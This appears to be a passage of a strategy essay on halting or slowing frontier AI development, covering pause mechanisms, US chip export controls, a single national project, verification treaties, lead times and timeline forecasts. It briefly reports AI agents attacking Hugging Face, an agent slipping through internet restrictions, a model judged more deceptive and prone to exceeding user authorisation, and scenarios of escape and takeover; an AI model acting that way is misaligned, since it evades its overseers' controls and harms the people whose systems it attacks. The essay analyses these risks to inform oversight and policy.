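Barnett and Scher describe three stages of a halt. The first is a response to an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer. The second is a pause of months or years, and the third is a moratorium that could last decades. Each stage needs different preparations. In an emergency, officials need to know who can order a data centre to shut down, and they need a backup way to do it. A moratorium needs treaties and the tools for tracking and checking chips described in an earlier section. An initial ability to halt development could be purely domestic, and Barnett and Scher ask whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow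 would have the legal power to do so.

The emergency stage looks useful under all three test plans. A slowdown needs a way to deal with cheating, and a regulator of many developers needs a way to stop one that has lost control of its system. Even a single leading project should be able to stop its own work if its AI turns out to be deceiving it, although its leaders would be under heavy pressure not to. The mechanisms for a long moratorium are much more controversial, because a government or group of governments could use them to decide who gets AI.

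Barnett and Scher reply that a switch under shared international control carries less risk of tyranny than a halt imposed by whichever country wins the race. This is a good argument for people who expect some kind of halt, but those who think no halt will ever be necessary have less reason to accept it, since they see the switch mostly as a new way to abuse power. The switch also can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Barnett and Scher ask how far dangerous AI would have to spread before a halt became impossible, and nobody seems to have a good answer.

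### Stopping alone

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading company can stop some of its work at short notice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that its coming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Meanwhile, it strengthened its test environments and expanded its monitoring, which increased the compute needed for the monitored activity by an estimated 20%. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

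In September, another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Days later it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described this as the normal course of business. That may be the most encouraging part, since companies will hold back models more often if doing so is routine.

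But both training pauses followed an accident, and OpenAI itself decided how long they should last. They were mainly for repairing containment and monitoring, which can take weeks, while solving a deep alignment problem might take years. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses.

When Bowman wrote his checklist, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing deployment or further scaling if it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough. He wanted the company to prepare for a pause, because planning could determine whether its finances and morale would recover. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

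The invented example shows why a company might want this condition. Suppose two developers have the same frontier and the same range, and one stops for a year to work on safety. Its rival still leaves the range after 20 months, or after 26 if the first developer publishes research that adds 3 points to the rival's range. So a halt by one developer delays the first unsafe system by at most six months, while a year's halt by both would delay it by 30 months.

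If the rival were instead 10 points behind and still rising by 15 a year, the leader could stop for eight months before the rival caught up. Anthropic's new policy therefore allows a pause when pausing unilaterally would achieve the most. But it protects least in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, and each company can decide for itself that its lead isn't significant enough.

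The change also shows that pledges can be unreliable milestones. Anthropic made the promise when its models were much less capable, and dropped it before it had to take a long and expensive pause. Anyone who had counted the promise as progress towards capability restraint would have had to start again.

### Stopping together

Anthropic and OpenAI now both call for measures that no company can take alone. Amodei promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic, which the company could provide by itself. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also called for coordination within the industry on the pace of progress and for global cooperation, both of which require other parties. Anthropic has since said it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing. OpenAI's Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that no company, industry or government could meet the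 challenge alone, and asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements.

A company that says "we'll stop if everyone else does" doesn't have to do anything while others keep going, though the statement accurately describes the position of any developer without a large lead. Proposing terms that would bind the company is better evidence of its sincerity.

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The other tests are essential because reinforcement learning can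 make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. The proposal doesn't yet include the details that would make a developer stop, which are where the first threshold should be and what a developer must do to pass it.

Mowshowitz suggested a simpler approach after OpenAI withdrew its model. Anthropic, which he thought was ahead, could hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another developer caught up. Such a conditional pause needs no treaty, and the company making the offer loses little if its rivals ignore it. It works best for releases, which everyone can see, because a promise not to train a model would need verification.

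Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which Mowshowitz welcomes. The body could decide what counts as a threshold and who checks. But three American companies can't halt development in China, or even at every company in the US. Barnett and Scher suggest that if the US had a big enough lead, it could pause first and use the time to negotiate with other countries. They add that those countries might take the offer more seriously because the US had given something up by pausing. If the lead were small, China would have to stop at the same time.

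## Goals whose value strategists dispute

Most of the goals so far probably do some good under each of the three test plans, once their obvious flaws are fixed. Four others have strong supporters and equally strong critics: widening one country's lead, merging its developers into a single national project, alerting governments to AI's strategic importance, and slowing development. Both sides usually want to avoid the same catastrophes, so it is worth looking for the premise they disagree about.

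### A national lead and the chip controls behind it

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly for military reasons. The argument that these controls also make AI safer has four premises:

1. As AI becomes dangerous, its developers will need extra time for safety work.
2. Chip controls widen the American lead.
3. China doesn't respond in a way that cancels the gain.
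4. The US spends the lead on safety.

The main disagreement is over premise 3. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), wants the US to offer China a deal once the US is clearly going to win, because China will then have no better option. Critics expect a country that is falling behind to speed up, steal more, and see any proposed limit as a trick to keep it behind.

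Premise 4 gets less attention than it should. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a larger lead gives the US less reason to race. But a government that has justified a national project by the need to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time. The same could happen if it justified export controls this way.

A rough calculation shows how much time chips can buy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If one side has *r* times as much compute as the other and then stops advancing, the other catches up after about

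8 × log₂(*r*) months.

A tenfold advantage is therefore worth about 27 months, and a twofold advantage eight.

This helps in judging the latest controls, which concern chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Cutting off a quarter would cost China

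8 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 3.3 months,

and cutting off a third would cost it 4.7. The real effect could be smaller if China replaced the chips, or larger if the shortage also slowed its research.

### What the controls achieved in 2025 and 2026

The US government loosened the controls and then tightened them again within a year. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The rule caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American customers, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

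Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing restricts imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could together do 10²⁶ operations in about five days.

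On 16 November, the US moved to restrict access to rented chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will give companies from China or other restricted countries more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling.

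Enforcement of US chip export controls has been uneven. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of the export-control bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the apparently unconfirmed claim that four Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow them to buy.

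Premise 2 is probably true, but the effect may be small. Companies wouldn't smuggle chips or rent them in Malaysia if they could easily get enough at home. But the best open-weight models, some of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones, and it is hard to say how far behind the Chinese models would be without the controls.

The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Beijing kept restricting H200s after Washington had agreed to sell them, which suggests that loosening the controls doesn't reverse China's drive for its own chips, though China might have wanted those chips anyway. But the November rule didn't prevent the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports. That promise was easy to make, however, and a deal that limits training would require much more trust. Analysts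 quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* think Beijing is ready to respond to further restrictions with its own.

### A single national project

The case for merging a country's developers into one project also has four premises:

1. Competing companies neglect safety.
2. A single project would end this competition and protect its model weights better.
3. By pooling compute, it would get far enough ahead of other countries to take its time.
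4. The people in charge wouldn't abuse their power.

Forethought doubts all of these. Regulation could reduce racing between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because rivals scrutinise each other's systems. A merged project would be harder to steal from, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. China might merge its own developers or try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad, because of premise 4, but it considers this very unclear.

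When there are several developers, each has a reason to expose the others' misconduct and experts who could do it. A single project would have fewer outside experts watching it, so someone could more easily train its AI to be secretly loyal to them. It would also be under less pressure to sell its best systems, and its leaders could keep them for themselves.

Supporters reply that a government could build in checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to block new training runs. Technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Staff could report dangers through a system like CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that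 critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These are good features, but strategists dispute whether they would survive. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A board can block a training run only while the president and the staff obey it, whereas a rival company doesn't need the project's permission to exist. It is hard to see how a purely domestic design could fully solve this problem. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a project run by several countries, partly to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Partner countries could be a stronger check than a board, though they would also give spies more places to look for secrets.

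Barnett and Scher oppose a US project for broader reasons. They list seven challenges, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, preventing misalignment and turning an advantage in AI into a decisive one. If the project had an independent 80% chance of meeting each challenge, it would have about a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of meeting all seven. At 90% each, the chance would still be only about 48%. The challenges aren't really independent, though, and a competent government might do well on several at once.

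Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

### Alerting governments

People who want to alert governments argue that only governments can regulate developers and sign treaties, that they won't do either until they take AI seriously, and that taking it seriously will make them careful. Critics mostly accept the first two claims but reject the third, because an official who learns that AI could decide the balance of power may conclude that their own country has to get it first.

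This fear has a well-known precedent. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard was afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt. The US built the bomb, while Germany never came close. By 1945, Szilard was petitioning to restrain its use.

Government attention to AI has brought both caution and racing. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Both reactions appeared in the same week in November 2026. The US tightened its chip controls, and then Trump told a summit audience that people needed to be cautious about AI but that he wouldn't allow "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

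Staying quiet probably wouldn't help much now. Barnett and Scher expect governments to get more involved anyway as AI becomes important to armies and economies, and the security incidents of 2026 alerted many officials without help from strategists. Strategists can still influence what officials hear first. A briefing that only describes how powerful AI will become makes the case for racing. Worried officials have an alternative if the briefing also explains that developers can't yet reliably control their agents and proposes a response, such as an incident reporting rule.

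This won't work on officials who think that loss of control is science fiction, because they will ignore that half of the briefing. But they are likely to hear about AI's military uses from someone else, so not briefing them doesn't make them any safer.

### Slowing development

For a long time, many people worried about AI risk dismissed slowing development as hopeless, a habit that AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* criticised. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks humanity should try hard to put itself in a position to slow down when safety requires it. He is also unusually open about what this could cost. The case for a slowdown needs four premises:

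1. Without more time, safety research may come too late.
2. During the slowdown, the risk from AI falls faster than other dangers add up.
3. The other leading developers slow down too.
4. The means of holding them to it don't do more harm than the slowdown prevents.

Premise 2 matters because safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes, so people die while they wait for it. Carlsmith uses a background death rate of about 0.75% a year for people alive today, and a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. In an invented example where the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a quarter each year, it drops by 2.5 points in the first year, 0.79 in the fifth, 0.59 in the sixth and just over 0.1 in the twelfth. Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today should stop waiting after about five years, when the yearly drop falls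 below 0.75 points. Someone who counts only existential catastrophes should stop after about twelve, when it falls below 0.1.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, considers only people alive today and uses a death rate of 2.5%, which in this example would justify a pause of about one year. So two people can agree completely about AI and still disagree about how long a pause should be, because one gives more weight to future generations.

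On premise 3, Carlsmith argues that the situation may be less hopeless than the usual comparison with an arms race suggests. In his example, extinction has a 50% chance if your country rushes to superintelligence, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if neither does. Let a surviving world led by your country be worth 1, one led by the rival *v*, and extinction 0. If neither rushes, assume that the surviving world is worth halfway between the two, or (1 + *v*)/2. When the rival holds back, your two options are worth

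rush: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

hold back: 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2.

Holding back is better if *v* is above 1/9. So if you expect your rival to hold back, it is better to do the same, unless you think a world led by your rival would be almost worthless. If you expect the rival to rush, it is better to rush too, provided you can win. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because hunters who trust each other catch a stag while those who don't settle for hares. Announcing that the other side will never cooperate can therefore make it true. The model fails if one side doesn't believe in the risk, since that side will rush whatever the other does.

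Carlsmith worries most about premise 4, and many critics disagree with supporters about it. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, as the US aviation authority does with planes. There is no neutral regulator between rival countries. If the US had to show an international body why its next model was safe, it would assume that its methods would leak to Beijing. The rivals might avoid this by sharing all their methods or merging their projects, or one of them might force the rest to obey. Merging or forced obedience would concentrate a great deal of power.

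thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, makes the same objection more forcefully, arguing that strict control over the world's compute would create a substantial risk of permanent authoritarian rule. Carlsmith replies that unrestrained development can concentrate power as well, and that a slowdown could give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances.

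A slowdown has other possible costs:

- Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states that restrain themselves less.
- A clumsy slowdown might cause a backlash without making anyone safer.
- Unused chips and better algorithms might pile up, creating an "overhang" that leads to a sudden jump when the limits end.

By the earlier formula, a hidden project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. This is one reason Carlsmith considers a pause of a few years feasible but doubts that one could last decades. He also disagrees with advocates who would give up on technical safety research to work only on a ban. That seems right, because if a pause can't last, someone has to use the time for that research.

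### Goals that everyone accepts may be too small

A strategist could avoid these disputes by working only on goals that nobody opposes. One objection is that people accept these goals because they don't change much. Barnett and Scher call a world of lightly regulated developers "extremely unsafe", and someone who agrees may see incident reports as a distraction.

Whether this is a good objection depends on how bad things are otherwise. Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of a global halt by two percentage points, while better security would cut the risk of catastrophe by half a point. A pessimist thinks a halt would cut the risk from 90% to 10%, so the campaign is worth

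0.02 × 80 = 1.6 points,

and clearly beats security. An optimist thinks a halt would cut it from 10% to 5%, so the campaign is worth only 0.1 points.

But the two often go together, since a halt also depends on secure model weights. Pessimists therefore have good reasons to pursue many of the uncontroversial goals, but not to pursue only those. The objection is strongest against a funder who chooses such goals mainly to avoid an argument.

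### The same tools can serve a usurper

Secure model weights, chip monitoring and government experts are useful to whoever controls them, including a leader who wants to seize power. If strategists can't tell who will be in charge in ten years, they can't be sure that these goals are safe.

One reply is that neglecting the tools is also dangerous, since someone planning a coup might steal a poorly guarded model. Another comes from The Intelligence Curse, which argues that a catastrophe would itself lead governments to centralise power. Defensive technologies that make a catastrophe less likely would therefore also protect liberty. This is a good argument for better vaccines and cyber defences, which don't give one office control over everyone else, but a weak one for chip monitoring.

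Strategists should ask whether they would still want tools like that if the politician they trust least were in charge. If not, the goal needs divided control, such as inspectors who answer to a legislature or a shutdown order that requires a court's approval. Such rules only help while people follow them, so it is safest to introduce them before the tool becomes powerful. A goal that is reliably beneficial only with these protections shouldn't be listed without them.

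### Effects that nobody can predict

Philosophers who write about cluelessness raise a deeper objection. Almost anything people do has effects that last for centuries, and these may be much larger than the intended ones. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves separates easy cases from hard ones. Helping someone cross the road might cause a future war, but it might just as well prevent one, so it seems reasonable to let these possibilities cancel out. In harder cases, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argues that people concerned with the long-run future may be unable to say whether an effective malaria charity does more good than one that grants wishes to sick children.

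More than ten years after OpenAI's founding in 2015, people who know AI strategy well still disagree about whether it was good for safety. The founders started the company partly because they were worried about AI safety. Its release of ChatGPT set off a commercial race but also brought public attention to the risks.

The problem also affects goals that look safe. Suppose securing model weights does 1 unit of direct good. It might also calm relations between the US and China, worth 10 units, or hide progress and frighten them into racing, worth −10. If these have probabilities *a* and *b*, the expected value is

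1 + 10(*a* − *b*).

If a strategist can only narrow *a* − *b* to between −0.2 and 0.2, the total could be anywhere from −1 to 3, so the strategist can't tell whether the goal does good or harm.

The strategist has three main replies. They could choose a best guess, say *a* − *b* = 0, and act on it, although the critic will call this number arbitrary. They could leave out the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest, but the decision may depend heavily on what they leave out. Or they could point out that doing nothing has unpredictable effects too, so cluelessness isn't a reason to prefer it. The last reply seems the strongest, but it only shows that working on the goal is no worse supported than ignoring it.

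This is a reason to prefer reversible goals with short causal chains. For example, a government can withdraw a reporting rule that backfires more easily than it can stop a race.

### What would change people's minds

Each of the four disputes partly depends on facts that strategists could learn:

| Goal | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A wider national lead | Chinese developers fall further behind as controls tighten, and a leader uses its lead to slow down | China catches up with its own chips, or leaves talks on AI because of the controls |
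| A single national project | An oversight board blocks a government AI project and the government obeys | A government dismisses overseers who object |
| Alerting governments | Newly briefed governments pay for testing and incident reporting | They mainly pay for programmes to build AGI first |
| Slowing development | Researchers solve important safety problems during a pause, and rivals check each other without revealing their methods | A pause produces little safety progress, or inspectors find large hidden projects |

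Some of this evidence will arrive too late. For example, nobody can fully test an oversight board until the project it oversees is powerful enough to ignore it.

China's reaction to the chip controls may become clearer sooner. The US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Beijing retaliates over chips but keeps working on the AI incident channel, export controls and at least modest agreements can probably coexist. If it abandons the channel and blames the November rule, critics of the controls will have much better evidence than they do now.

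## Which goals must come first and how long they take

Strategists can't wait for all of this evidence, because some goals take years to reach and others depend on them. The longest chain leads to an agreed slowdown:

experts and access → tools and inspectors → verification → treaty

Neither the US nor China would sign a treaty that it couldn't check. *If you can't trust, then verify* says that the less you trust an adversary, the more verification you need. Verification takes devices in data centres and inspectors who understand the readings. To design the devices and train the inspectors, governments need people who know how developers run their models, and some access to the places where they run them.

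Security is a secondary part of this chain. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists a trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges. A government will hesitate to admit foreign monitors if it thinks they could help someone steal model weights.

Governments could sign a simple agreement on AI training before precise verification tools exist and refine it later, provided that better tools follow soon. A simple agreement can rely on crude checks, because it is easier to confirm that a site has stopped all training than to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

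### Lead times

Suppose governments and developers start serious work in January 2027:

| Goal | Lead time | Finish | Does money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cleared technical staff | 6–18 months for a clearance | July 2027 – July 2028 | Little |
| Verification tools | 1–2 years | January 2028 – January 2029 | Probably a lot at first |
| SL5 security for weights | Option by the end of 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch it on | Mid-2029 – mid-2030 | Little |
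| US testing centre with 184 staff | About three years | Early 2030 | Somewhat |

The SL5 dates are the task force's own targets, and its engineers began well before 2027. Extra money won't do much to speed up a chip's design cycle or a background check. Money can help more with verification tools, because work on most of the pieces has hardly started and the field is small enough for individual grants to matter. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recently recommended several grants in this area.

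The last row assumes that an organisation can't easily more than double in a year, a rule of thumb from a critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario. If the American centre has about 22 people, roughly what its budget would pay for, doubling every year for three years would bring it to 22 × 2³ = 176. The British institute attracted senior people within months, so a determined government might grow the centre faster than this.

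A government that hires its experts first and then starts on verification tools needs 18 to 42 months, and finishes between July 2028 and July 2030. If it does both at once, it could finish by January 2029 at the latest, although the slowest part would set the date. CFG rated hiring as more urgent than verification, but given the lead times, it seems better to start them together.

### Plan A's calendar

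*AI 2040: Plan A* is the fullest dated sequence. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises it year by year:

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency act that changes little |
| 2028 | AI becomes the biggest issue in the US election |
| 2029 | The US proposes a deal and China accepts; owners declare their compute and all new training stops |
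| 2030 | Research restarts, with almost all of it open to view |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% in a year |
| 2034 | Each side can count on the other's new data centres being destroyed if the deal collapses |
| 2035 | Developers pause at AI that matches top human experts in every field |
| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful move towards superintelligence |

The deal begins crudely, as the chain allows, and the negotiators agree on detailed rules only in 2030.

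The scenario still assumes a lot will happen before 2029. American leaders must believe the race is out of control. China must believe it is behind, so that an enforced tie looks attractive. The monitoring devices must be nearly ready when the two sides sign, so if engineers need two years to build them, they have to start by about the end of 2027. The scenario leaves some slack, because without a deal, AI would not fully automate AI research until 2030.

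The deal also has to last about 11 years. Astral Codex Ten compares it with the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for decades before lapsing in 2026, and with the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years.

### The odds and the fallback plans

Five of the scenario's authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3–15%. (The 5–20% mentioned earlier includes anything similar.) Eli Lifland, one of the five, also estimated how well each plan would turn out if the US attempted it from early 2029:

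| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds of it happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends its lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own developers through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading developer spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
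| D | Developers race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures and is confident only that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. His colleagues disagree with him and with each other, with estimates of the risk of a takeover under Plan C ranging from 20% to 70%.

Taken at face value, the table helps to compare campaigns. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by

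0.10 × (72 − 25) = 4.7 points,

while shifting the same amount from D to C+ raises it by 2 points. A campaign for domestic regulation would need to move a bit more than twice as much probability to do as much good. That may well be easier, since it doesn't need China's consent.

The team has moved in this direction, since Kokotajlo now wants the US to regulate at home first. In August 2026, besides rules on how developers divide their compute, the team suggested letting them automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In November, AI Futures Project called verified disclosure of how companies allocate compute "a promising first step".

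### Doubts about the politics and the length of the halt

One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians will connect AI with China by 2028, because politicians see the two as separate issues. The reader also wonders why a president who accepted the danger would leave the technology with private companies instead of taking them over.

When Lawfare teased Daniel Kokotajlo about assuming that his own recommendations come true, he said the assumption was deliberate. He explained that many plans prove unworkable once someone works out in detail what carrying them out would involve, so his team wrote its own plan as a story. This is a good way to find out whether the plan would work if adopted, but it doesn't make adoption more likely, and the low odds the team gives it suggest that they know this.

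Other critics want a longer halt, which the authors call Plan S. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, but that it would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime.

The critic who worried about slow-growing agencies replies that governments could destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and that rebuilding would then take 10 to 20 years. A broken treaty would matter much less, because nobody could race straight away. He also trusts governments more to control physical objects than to judge which new algorithms are dangerous.

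One author answered that this is "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". He worries that 100,000 hidden chips might give their owner a decisive advantage in a world with almost no other chips, whereas they would give little advantage in a world full of monitored data centres. The critic thinks that spies would probably find such a project and that most of the chips would break after about five years.

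The critic's idea is attractive because it uses a long lead time to benefit safety. But governments would have to wreck a very valuable industry, and any government willing to do that would probably have agreed to Plan A already.

### Which goals arrive in time

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so useful that the company would rather lay off a research team made up of the best people in the world than stop using AI for research.

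Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's updated median as mid-2030.

A simple model in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how such a date comes about. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

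5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They published the update quickly and warn that it may contain errors. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

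The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is at the other extreme. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI must beat a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could automate AI research long before that. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report. Even so, its experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

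| Forecast | Date | First cleared staff | Verification tools | SL5 | 184 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman researcher | End of 2027 | If clearance takes under a year | No | No | No |
| Kokotajlo in August, automated coder | May 2028 | If clearance takes under 16 months | If they take under 16 months | No | No |
| Lifland in April, automated coder | Mid-2030 | Yes | Yes | Just | Yes |
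| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2047–2050 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, which assumes that nobody slows down, verification tools would miss the end of 2027 by at most about a year, and SL5 would miss it by 18 to 30 months. A one-year pause by the leading developers could therefore be enough to get the tools ready for a treaty, and the treaty could then provide the time needed for SL5. On short timelines, then, the ability to pause domestically has to come first. Lifland and colleagues recommend roughly this sequence, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

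Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he rejects plans that need until after 2027 to work, and also plans that fail if AI takes longer. That seems right, because Lifland's median forecast for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027 within months.

Goals that may be finished too late are still worth starting. Suppose the chance that a superhuman AI researcher exists is 45% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2028. Verification tools ready in January 2028 would then have a 55% chance of arriving before it, and tools ready a year later would have a 25% chance. The year's delay lowers the chance by 30 percentage points, but even the later tools have a decent chance of being useful.

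### Recognising a milestone

Forecasters rely on indicators such as the speed-up in coding because outsiders can't observe whether a company would rather lay off its engineers than give up AI. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times. An earlier METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In Kokotajlo's simple model, the automated coder arrives in September 2027 if the starting speed-up is 4, and about 20 months later, in May 2029, if it is 1.2.

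This is why it matters who judges how much a company's tools help. Its staff may overestimate the benefit, and an outsider without access can only guess. METR's estimate changed the forecasters' minds more than any other evidence did.

Security levels are a real example of an indicator that a company can meet while missing the goal. AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic and OpenAI don't deserve the rough SL3 grade mentioned earlier, because they aren't secure against their own AI agents. It grants that they may do better on protecting weights alone. RAND built its scale around people stealing weights, so a company could meet every SL3 requirement and still have agents breaking into other companies' systems.

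The opposite can happen too. The forecasters used a survey question to track how much the public cares about AI. The survey showed no change, though the forecasters think AI is plainly a bigger public issue than it was a year ago, and they now wonder whether they chose the wrong measure.

Indicators for slow goals should also come early enough to act on. If governments need verification tools by January 2029, a device should be running in a working data centre by January 2028, with engineers chosen by the other side already trying to fool it. A prototype in a friendly laboratory would be much weaker evidence. If the device isn't running in a data centre by then, governments still have a year to add money or prepare a simpler agreement that doesn't need it.

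IFP proposes that officials set thresholds in advance for risky kinds of automated AI research. Crossing one would trigger incentives for developers to move compute and staff to safety work or to serving customers. Deciding the response beforehand makes a warning harder to dismiss. But it also gives developers a reason to report results just under the threshold, so someone other than the developer should do the measuring.
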